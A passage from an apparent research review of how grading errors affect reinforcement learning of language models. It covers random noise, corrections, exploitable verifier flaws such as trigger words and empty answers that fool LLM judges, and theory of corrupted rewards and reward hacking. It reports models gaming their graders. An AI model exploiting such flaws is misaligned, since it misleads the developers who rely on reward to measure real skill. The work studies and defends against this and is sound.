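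Their experiment with judge models also seems to show that false positives harm training. A judge with 30 billion parameters trained Qwen3 8B to a peak of 0.871, while one with 4 billion reached only 0.704. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct work, but a larger share of what the small judge accepted was wrong. Plesner and colleagues again advise caution, because they measured each judge on the outputs of the model it was training, and a model that writes more wrong programs gives its judge more chances to accept one. The scores the small judge gave also kept rising while true performance fell, which suggests that its errors were not random.

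Task difficulty is a developer's best guide to which random grading errors are worth paying to remove. New environments usually target skills that the model has not yet mastered, so removing false positives there should help more per dollar than removing false negatives.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, the software can compensate for them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing so.

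Backward correction works out what the reward would have been on average without the errors:

*corrected reward = (training reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J*

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, a pass counts as 1.14 and a fail as −0.29, so correct rollouts average 1 and wrong ones average 0. Rescaling rewards this way requires knowing both error rates, and it becomes unstable when J, which is one minus the sum of those rates, is small. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, a pass counts as 6 and a fail as −4, so each grading error shifts the reward by 10 instead of 1.43.

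Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives each pass a weight equal to that rate and each fail a weight equal to that rate minus one, or +0.1 and −0.9 in the first example. Correct rollouts then average zero, and wrong ones average −0.7, or minus J. Training makes wrong rollouts less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers and counting each overturned rejection as a false negative.

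Either correction has to be applied after GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. This removes any stretching or shifting of a two-valued reward, so a correction applied earlier would have no effect.

Random errors leave the average direction of training right, so correcting for them has limited benefit. El Mansouri and colleagues mostly trained with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In that variant, their correction (the backward formula) amounts to dividing every advantage by J. A developer could produce the same update with a higher learning rate and a weaker drift penalty.

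Even so, the correction helped in every test with this variant. A selection of their results with artificial errors, in per cent of problems solved:

| Model and test | False positives / negatives | Correct grading | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 20% / 30% | 74.3 | 65.9 | 70.6 |
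| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |

In the top row, corrected training with noisy grades beat training with correct grades. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise. A simpler possibility is that larger updates or a weaker penalty would have helped this model even without noise, in which case part of the gain is unrelated to grading errors.

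When the grading errors came from actual reward models instead of being artificially added, the correction added between 2.3 and 6.7 points on GSM8K and between 0.1 and 1.5 points on a set of programming problems. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the reward models' error rates on a fifth of the training data, after altering numbers or inserting bugs in half of the correct answers. Reward models may accept a model's own mistakes more often than these inserted ones, so the true false-positive rates could be higher.

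Gupta and Joshi report similar gains for Cai and colleagues' methods. With actual verifiers, the corrections raised scores 1.2 to 2.8 points above those achieved with a rule-based checker. When false negatives depended on the format of the answer, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. But forward correction failed in a separate study where the wrong answer keys came from the model's own mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. The method can only correct errors that behave roughly as its formula assumes.

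### Mostly Qwen models, mathematics and code

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. The trained models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Rad and colleagues tested one Qwen model, only on code, and Plesner and colleagues repeated their runs often enough to report intervals only for Qwen3 8B. Qwen models are an awkward choice for studying random grading errors because some of them improve on mathematics tests even when the reward is random.

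Results for other model families are few and inconsistent. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, it reached about the same peak with and without noise, but even with clean grading its score fell from 0.658 at the peak to 0.505 by the end. Llama models had both the smallest and the largest loss among the models El Mansouri and colleagues tested. GLM4 9B tolerated inverting 10% of groups as well as Qwen3 8B did.

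Outside mathematics and code, Plesner and colleagues ran a small test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training, 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 after training with 30% of groups inverted. Each setting had only one run, and clean training gained only six points, so a moderate loss would be hard to detect. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifier errors in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, although many of the environments developers now buy are agentic.

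## Repeatable grading errors that a model can learn to trigger

Random grading errors average out because they don't consistently reward any particular wrong answer. But if a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word, a model gets the reward whenever it uses that word, and further training strengthens the habit. In experiments, the effects of such repeatable errors have ranged from none to a complete loss of the skill being trained, and the error rate before training did not predict how severe the effect would be.

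### Why averaging fails

Suppose a model gets 20% of its sums right, and the verifier accepts every correct answer as well as any rollout containing a certain word. The word appears in 5% of right rollouts and 5% of wrong ones, so the false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95.

If those errors were random, a wrong rollout would earn 0.05 on average and a correct one would earn 1. But a wrong rollout that contains the word earns 1 every time, the same as a correct one. The group mean is about 0.24 (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2), so both kinds of rollout score 0.76 above it. Training reinforces using the word as strongly as correct arithmetic, and using the word is much easier to learn.

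Once every rollout contains the word, every rollout earns a 1 and the model learns nothing more. The false-positive rate has risen from 5% to 100%, and J has fallen from 0.95 to 0.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic, which a computer can grade perfectly, so they could add errors of their choosing and still measure true reward. Each problem involved adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using four rollouts for each of 64 new questions per step. With correct grading, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

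Some of the planted errors were random flips, as in the studies of random noise. Others depended on the output. The verifier might accept wrong answers that came close to the right one, accept anything containing a chosen word, or reject correct answers written in a particular format or language. Egashira and colleagues sorted the results into four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** the verifier makes practically no errors, and true reward rises as intended.
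- **Delayed:** true reward lags behind the ideal run but eventually reaches a similar level.
- **Plateau:** true reward rises, then settles at a lower level.
- **Collapse:** true reward eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table shows the percentage of 500 new sums that the models solved on the first attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
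| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about three points. Accepting near misses lowered it by 16, and accepting "python" reduced it to zero. Under random rejections, OLMo scored 80.0 and had not caught up after 500 steps, so a delay can outlast the training budget.

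The near misses show how a plateau forms. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer, because nearly all of them fell within the tolerance. Getting close to the right answer takes mostly sound arithmetic, so the models kept what they had learned, but getting the last digits right no longer earned them any extra reward.

These patterns held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, Egashira and colleagues tested only one kind of arithmetic problem, and the grading errors they used were much simpler than those of most real graders.

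### Why "python" did more harm than "Certainly"

A model could exploit either word by adding it to an otherwise normal solution. The models did roughly this with "Certainly", opening with the word and then working through the sum as before. Their accuracy stalled because the reward no longer depended on the answer. With "python", they wrote useless code and gave arbitrary answers, because using the word also changed how they approached the problem.

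Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger. Take a large sample of rollouts, grade them correctly and compute each one's advantage. Then average over the rollouts that contain the trigger:

*C(t) = (sum of A(y) over all rollouts y in S) ÷ (number of rollouts in S)*

Here S is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger t, and A(y) is the advantage of rollout y under correct grading. A positive conditional advantage means that rollouts with the trigger are better than average. For example, in a group of eight rollouts with two correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A trigger that appears in one correct and one wrong rollout then has a conditional advantage of +0.58, while a trigger that appears in two wrong rollouts has −0.58.

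The other thing that matters is how often the trigger appears before training, because the verifier can reward only what the model already writes. To study the two factors together, Egashira and colleagues sampled 10,240 rollouts from untrained OLMo and picked out three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained about 60 copies of the model, each with a different phrase as the trigger. Four of the results:

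| Trigger phrase | Share of rollouts before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but "Reason step by" destroyed the skill, while "Let me verify" did no visible harm. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions given with each sum. It was common enough for training to amplify, and the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was half as common and disappeared during training.

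A phrase that tends to appear in correct solutions caused a plateau even when it was fairly rare. Learning addition also made the model use the phrase more often, until the verifier accepted everything.

The disappearance of "let me verify" is harder to explain. The faulty verifier rewarded the phrase whenever it appeared, so a rollout containing it could never have a negative advantage. Presumably the model learned arithmetic mainly from the many correct solutions that lacked the phrase, and adopting their style made it use the phrase less. The phrase appeared in about one rollout in 17, which is not rare by the standards of real exploits, so the experiment does not show what happens to an exploit that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts.

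The same flaw can also be disastrous for one model and irrelevant to another. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" and learned as well as it did with correct grading. But accepting near misses now led to collapse at every tolerance except the tightest.

### A smaller error that did more harm

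Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of near misses the verifier accepted, allowing wrong answers only above the right one or only below it. This one-sided verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version, so its false-positive rate before training is lower, but the models trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo.

Suppose the right answer is 100. If a two-sided verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, a model whose answers fall slightly above or below 100 will pass. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, the same model fails whenever its answer is a little low. Answers centered on 105 are more likely to pass, so training rewards a consistent overestimate. The false-positive rate measures how often wrong answers pass, but not whether they push the model toward a particular error.

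Making a loophole less reliable reduced the harm. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not end in collapse. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word, and training went almost as well as with correct grading. A loophole that always works earns at least as much reward as trying to solve the problems, but one that works half the time earns less once the model can solve more than half of them, which both models learn to do.

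Some triggers are also hard for models to produce. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range, the models mostly failed to exploit this error. The false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, though it rose to around 50% for wider ranges.

### Why wrongly rejecting correct answers usually does less harm

A model can learn to avoid false negatives as well as trigger false positives, but when it avoids a false negative, it still has to solve the problem to earn the reward. In the experiment with the formula marker, the models stopped using the rejected format and then learned arithmetic almost as well as they would have with correct grading.

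Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case, a verifier that rejected every answer in English. At first it rejected nearly all correct answers, so the models received almost no reward. Qwen then learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that made the language-identification program misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, after a longer delay than with the formula marker. Someone looking only at accuracy would not have known that Qwen had switched languages or that OLMo had learned to write nonsense around its answers.

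Combining errors can change the result. When the verifier rejected English answers but otherwise accepted anything containing "Certainly", Qwen switched to Chinese. This kept it from using the trigger, and its learning was only delayed, but OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely.

False negatives do more harm when the model cannot avoid them. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, all rollouts in that subject get a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from them. A less extreme case is an answer key that lists only one of several correct answers. Whether a correct answer is rejected then depends on the question, so no general change of format will prevent it.

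Ordinary answer checkers seem to lower final accuracy in this way. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule-based checker and reached an average of 55.0% on six benchmarks. When they had a small judge model recheck every answer the checker rejected, the average rose to 57.3%, though training took 25.7% longer. Longer training with the checker alone did not close the gap. On general science questions, where the checker recognised only 47% of correct answers, rechecking added 3.6 points. Gupta and Joshi report a similar loss in Xu and colleagues' work, where training reached 51.8% with the original checker and 54.5% with its false negatives repaired.

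### Judges that accept empty answers

Adding a judge recovers correct answers but also introduces false positives that a model can learn to trigger. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when one of their training runs failed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the question, the model's response and the correct answer, and decided whether the response matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had stopped solving problems and wrote only an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted. Gupta and Joshi report that 94% of the outputs were eventually "Thought Process:".

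The judge accepted the words "Thought process:" alone as a correct answer 67% to 91% of the time, depending on the set of questions. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this error, because the judge scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a benchmark for such judges, and agreed closely with human graders.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten such empty answers on a range of judges. On average, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0% of them and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 12.4%. But in one set of mathematics problems, Claude accepted a single blank space as the answer to 57.7% of them. Larger judges did not reliably have lower error rates. In the Qwen2.5 family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined good accuracy with fairly low error rates, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

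Some apparent remedies only partly worked. Having the judge reason first and then taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter judge's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the larger judge cut its error rate from 87.6% to zero on school-level word problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions.

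Training the judge on examples worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined set accepted the ten empty answers only 0.1% of the time, without losing accuracy elsewhere. They did not test whether a model in training would find new ways to fool the judge.

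In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Li and colleagues trained a model against a judge in ten runs on competition mathematics. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs within about 170 steps. The setup was the same each time, so chance evidently affected whether a run found the judge's flaw. Fine-tuning the judge on the tokens it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tokens that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

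In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a model learned to fool a fine-tuned judge. This was the same small judge that had given the useful second opinions, but extra training had raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%. The model learned to earn reward by submitting a single brace or a long string of gibberish. Huang and colleagues detected the problem by using GPT-4o to regrade a sample of answers at each checkpoint. GPT-4o's grades fell while the training reward shot up. The model's best average before the collapse was 55.6%, hardly better than with the rule-based checker alone.

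Accuracy did not collapse in the same kind of training when the judge gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, and the judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence the verdict when the judge writes out its reasoning. They tested only one judge without written reasoning in training, against a 7-billion-parameter model.

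### Leaky unit tests with little effect on accuracy

Unit tests also make repeatable errors, but these did no measurable harm to accuracy in the most careful experiment on them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compares two ways of grading the same 250 MBPP programming exercises. One set of models trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with a separate suite of about 105 per task. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. The researcher registered the main analyses before collecting the data.

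Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B earned 8.37 points more training reward with the original tests than with the longer suite, but the version trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new problems. The upper bound for this loss was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit the study had set in advance.

The original tests did reward wrong answers. On tasks that an audit before training had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the longer suite, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the longer suite, so training reinforced only false positives there. But the share of false positives did not grow over the 400 steps. It did not grow over 800 steps in two other model families either, though only one of those two experiments could have detected a modest rise.

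The most likely reason is that no single behaviour earned the false rewards. Writing "python" was rewarded on every sum, so each success made the next one more likely. But a program that mishandles an edge case in one exercise earns no reward on the next. In the largest recurring source of false passes, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. Untrained models also made most of the same characteristic mistakes, which suggests that the tests were rewarding existing errors rather than training the model to cheat.

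The result offers only limited reassurance. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one might find an exploit that works across many test suites, such as altering the test files. Even with the better tests, training improved accuracy by only about two to three points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be around a third of the gain. On new problems whose original tests were leaky, Qwen improved 1.6 points less when trained with the original tests than with the better ones, but a DeepSeek model improved more.

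### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner et al.) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) appear to reach opposite conclusions.

Zhu and Kang started from an experiment by Shao and colleagues, who had trained a model on mathematics problems with supposedly incorrect answer keys. The model came within 5% of the accuracy achieved with correct keys. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of the incorrect answers and found that eight were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check with language models and manual inspection, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems whose keys were wrong.

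They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned-up wrong keys. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on AIME competition problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC problems. The accuracy drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With 50% wrong keys, none of five more recent training algorithms did noticeably better than plain GRPO.

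The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's data rewarded the same wrong answer each time a problem came up, whereas Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors in their main experiment every time. Another difference is that the wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's data came from the untrained model itself, so they were mistakes it was already inclined to make.

J does not describe this situation well. If every key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts collapse. But the trained model solved more problems on the first attempt than the untrained model, about as many as when Zhu and Kang rewarded any answer in the required box. Given several attempts per problem, however, it solved fewer than the untrained model. When Zhu and Kang replaced the keys with random numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the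 untrained model's.

The two sides roughly agree about low error rates. Making 10% of the answer keys wrong lowered scores by 1.5 points in Zhu and Kang's experiment, and inverting the grades in 10% of groups lowered scores by about 0.6 points in Plesner and colleagues'. The models and tests differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but neither suggests that a few wrong grades ruin a training run. The two sides disagree mainly about high error rates, where it matters whether the errors repeat.

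Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found that 372 of the reference answers needed correction. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one. They argue that random flips are a poor model of rule-based verifiers. This holds for answer keys and unit tests, but less well for a judge model whose verdict on the same answer can vary.

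### How often a correct verifier has to step in

A developer who can't grade every training step correctly might still be able to grade some of them correctly. Egashira and colleagues tested this by switching between the faulty verifier and a correct one during training. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the correct verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, this only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the correct verifier on every second step. With 256 rollouts per step, a 500-step run would need about 12,800 correct grades to cover one step in ten and 64,000 to cover every second step.

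The models mostly kept using the trigger even when the remedy worked. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which both verifiers rewarded. The faulty verifier then gave every rollout the same reward, so the model learned nothing from the steps that verifier graded, and nearly all further progress came from the correctly graded steps. Correct grading was easy here because a computer can check a sum, but grading a software repair correctly may require an engineer to read the code.

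## What theory says about learning from a corrupted reward

Egashira and colleagues could rescue some of their runs by switching to a correct verifier, but most developers have only the faulty one. Reinforcement learning theorists have worked on this problem since before the current wave of language model training, and have proved how much a learner can recover from bad rewards under various assumptions. Some of the guarantees are encouraging when only a small share of the rewards is wrong, but none covers GRPO training on tasks with an exploit.

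### Why some assumption is unavoidable

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may be corrupt. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game gets a high observed reward by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets again and again, though it loses every race.

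An agent's regret is the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any agent could have. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1, 0.8 becomes 0.2 and so on, while the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two then add up to 1 per step, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other.

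Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most q states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach every state and stay there, and where high rewards are common. At least half the states give a reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth give 0.9 or more.

An agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the true reward it could have earned, because the highest observed reward may be in a corrupt state. In an environment with 1,000 states, its regret can reach 0.999 per step when only two states are corrupt. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because it has no way to learn which states are corrupt.

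In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting that state, so no other observation can contradict an inflated reward. The agent can work out the true reward by cross-checking if it can also observe that reward from another state known to be safe, or from more than 2q other states when at most q of them are corrupt. For example, if at most three sources are corrupt, the majority of seven is always right.

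For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a second grader that the rollout cannot influence, or a panel of graders. A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together counted as about two independent votes.

### Choosing at random among good options

Without a cross-check, an agent can still protect itself by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose a share *c* of all states is corrupt and the threshold is δ. At least 1 − δ of the states reach the threshold, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *c* ÷ (1 − δ). Any other pick earns at least δ:

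*guaranteed true reward = δ × (1 − c ÷ (1 − δ))*

The best threshold is 1 − √*c*, which gives the bound that Everitt and colleagues prove:

*average regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √c)²*

If 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. At least a tenth of the states reach it, and at most a tenth of those are corrupt, so the agent's average reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is at most 0.19 below the maximum of 1.

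| Corrupt states | Threshold | Highest chance of picking a corrupt state | Highest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 32% | 0.53 |

The bound holds wherever an adversary places the corrupt states, as long as there are no more than q of them. But q is a number of states, and for a language model a state is roughly one possible answer to one task, so a developer who knows only that 1% of environments are exploitable does not know what share of possible answers the verifiers misgrade.

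The assumption that high rewards are common also fails for pass-or-fail tasks, because it rules out any state with a true reward of zero. On these tasks, choosing at random among the accepted attempts protects least when the model finds the task hard. If 10% of a model's attempts are correct and another 1% use an exploit, a random choice is correct 91% of the time. If only 1% are correct and the exploit rate is still 1%, it is correct half the time.

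GRPO does not choose this way, because it keeps making accepted answers more likely. The ordinary randomness in language model sampling is not enough to protect against a corrupted reward. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which most actions lead to a corrupt state, so an agent that sometimes acts at random still spends nearly all its time there.

They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. With four good tiles on the grid, a standard learning algorithm earned an average true reward of 0.01 and a quantilising agent earned 0.77. With one good tile and the same threshold, the quantilising agent earned 0.05.

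### Undoing errors with a known error table

If grading errors follow known probabilities, a learner can cancel them on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, put the probabilities in a table with a row for each true reward and a column for each observed one. Suppose a grader awards 0, ½ or 1 and makes only one kind of mistake, giving half marks to a fifth of worthless answers:

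| True reward | Observed 0 | Observed ½ | Observed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| ½ | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Counting every observed 0 as −0.125 corrects this. Worthless answers then average 0.8 × (−0.125) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0, as they should. In general, multiplying the list of possible rewards by the inverse of the table gives the corrected rewards. The inverse exists only if no row is a weighted sum of the others. For instance, if worthless and half-right answers received the same mix of scores, no correction could separate them.

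When the only rewards are pass and fail, this correction is the backward correction that Cai and colleagues later used with GRPO. Gupta and Joshi point out that J is then the determinant of the table, which is zero when the table has no inverse. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges to the best behaviour with corrected rewards. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows in proportion to one over J squared, so it doubles when J falls from 1 to 0.7 and is a hundred times larger when J is 0.1. On five Atari games, the correction raised the average score of proximal policy optimisation by 84.6% at a 10% error rate and by 80.8% at 30%.

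This is consistent with the impossibility result of Everitt and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues assume that errors depend only on the true reward. An exploit breaks that assumption. If a verifier accepts any answer containing a certain word, and 5% of wrong answers contain it, the correction counts a pass as 1 and a fail as −0.05. This is right on average across wrong answers, but each wrong answer containing the word still earns 1, the same as a correct answer. Using a separate error rate for answers with the word would solve this, but a developer who knew about the word could fix the verifier instead.

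Estimating the table from training data does not help either. Wang and colleagues estimate it by observing the reward for the same action in the same state many times, which reveals only errors that vary. A test suite makes the same error each time, so the repeated observations agree. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) trains a network to recover the true reward without a known table, and its methods won or tied in 44 of 48 settings. These methods still assume that errors depend only on the true reward. The network also moves each reward towards the one it predicts is most likely in that situation, and if an exploit works reliably, that reward is full marks.

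Corrections for checker errors in GRPO usually treat the errors within a group as independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tests this assumption on rollouts from Qwen2.5 models. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures in groups of eight, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean that the whole group fails together. They caution that part of this correlation may arise because some questions are harder to grade.

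### Losses that grow with the amount of corruption

Research on corruption-robust reinforcement learning allows errors that are not random. An adversary may tamper with the rewards, and often with how the environment responds to actions, and the guarantee weakens as the tampering adds up. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a representative result for T episodes, where an episode corresponds to a rollout. The adversary knows everything that happened in earlier episodes. The corruption in one episode is roughly the largest change the adversary makes to the value of any action in any state, and C is the total over all episodes. The regret of their algorithm over all T episodes is at most of the order of

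*min(1/Δ, √T) + C*

Here Δ is the gap in expected reward between the best and second-best policies, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. The result requires finitely many states and actions, and episodes of fixed length, but the algorithm doesn't need C as an input.

Suppose an adversary corrupts 1% of a million episodes, and each corrupted episode adds 1 to C. Then √T is 1,000 and C is 10,000, so the total loss is on the order of 11,000, or about 1.1% of the available reward, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem.

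No algorithm can avoid a loss that grows with C. If the adversary swaps the rewards of the two best options in the first C episodes, those rewards give a learner no basis for choosing the better one. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that, with enough episodes, there are problems on which any algorithm loses at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C ÷ 64, even if it is given the value of C. Here H is the number of steps in an episode and d is a measure of the problem's complexity.

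Wei and colleagues measure corruption by the largest change to the reward possible in each episode, whether or not the learner exploits it. If training uses a single environment with an exploit that is always present, every episode is therefore corrupt, total corruption C grows as fast as the number of episodes T, and the guarantee becomes meaningless. In a mixture where 1% of tasks are exploitable, only about 1% of episodes are corrupt, however often the model uses the exploits. What matters would then be the share of rollouts spent on flawed tasks.

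*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) studies policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, when an adversary may change a share ε of the episodes in any way. Even with unlimited data, no algorithm can then reliably find a policy whose shortfall from the best one is smaller than the order of ε. The paper also gives an algorithm that is provably robust to this adversary if expected future reward is a weighted sum of known features. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, count the size of the errors as well as the number of corrupted episodes. That distinction matters little when every grading error turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, because all the errors are then the same size.

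These guarantees apply to specially designed algorithms, and GRPO is not one of them, so they don't imply that making 1% of tasks exploitable lowers its performance by about 1%. The omitted factors can also be very large. One component that Wei and colleagues use multiplies C by the number of states and the number of actions. With only 100 states and ten actions, that turns a 1% loss into a bound larger than all the available reward, and a language model faces far more possible texts than that. Regret also measures only lost reward on the training tasks, not whether the model cheats elsewhere.

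### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

A stricter approach is to ask which imperfect rewards are safe however hard a learner optimises them. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Their definition doesn't depend on how many states or episodes are corrupt, or on how training moves from one policy to another.

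One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but is worth less to the owner. Rewarding the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, because a set of rooms that scores higher than another is then never worth less to the owner.

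That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns a proxy reward of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 but a true reward of 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner can make any small change to its action probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. But with a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

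A language model's outputs are also probabilistic. Suppose a verifier judges every program correctly except for one wrong program, which it accepts. A model that submits this program half the time and otherwise fails scores 0.5. A model that solves the task 40% of the time scores 0.4, so the first model earns more reward even though it never solves the task. The theorem may not apply in full, because a model has too few adjustable weights to make every possible small change to its behaviour, but this pair of policies is enough to make the verifier hackable. Random errors at the same rate on every task don't make a verifier hackable as long as J is positive, because the average training reward then rises in step with the true reward.

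Almost every real verifier is hackable in this sense, so the definition does little to identify the dangerous ones. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which deliberately flawed rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a developer would notice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under an initial policy, and reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues. Egashira and colleagues' "python" error would count because it left accuracy below its starting point, but their "Certainly"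 error would not, because accuracy still rose, though less than with correct grading.

### The missing theory of exploits under GRPO

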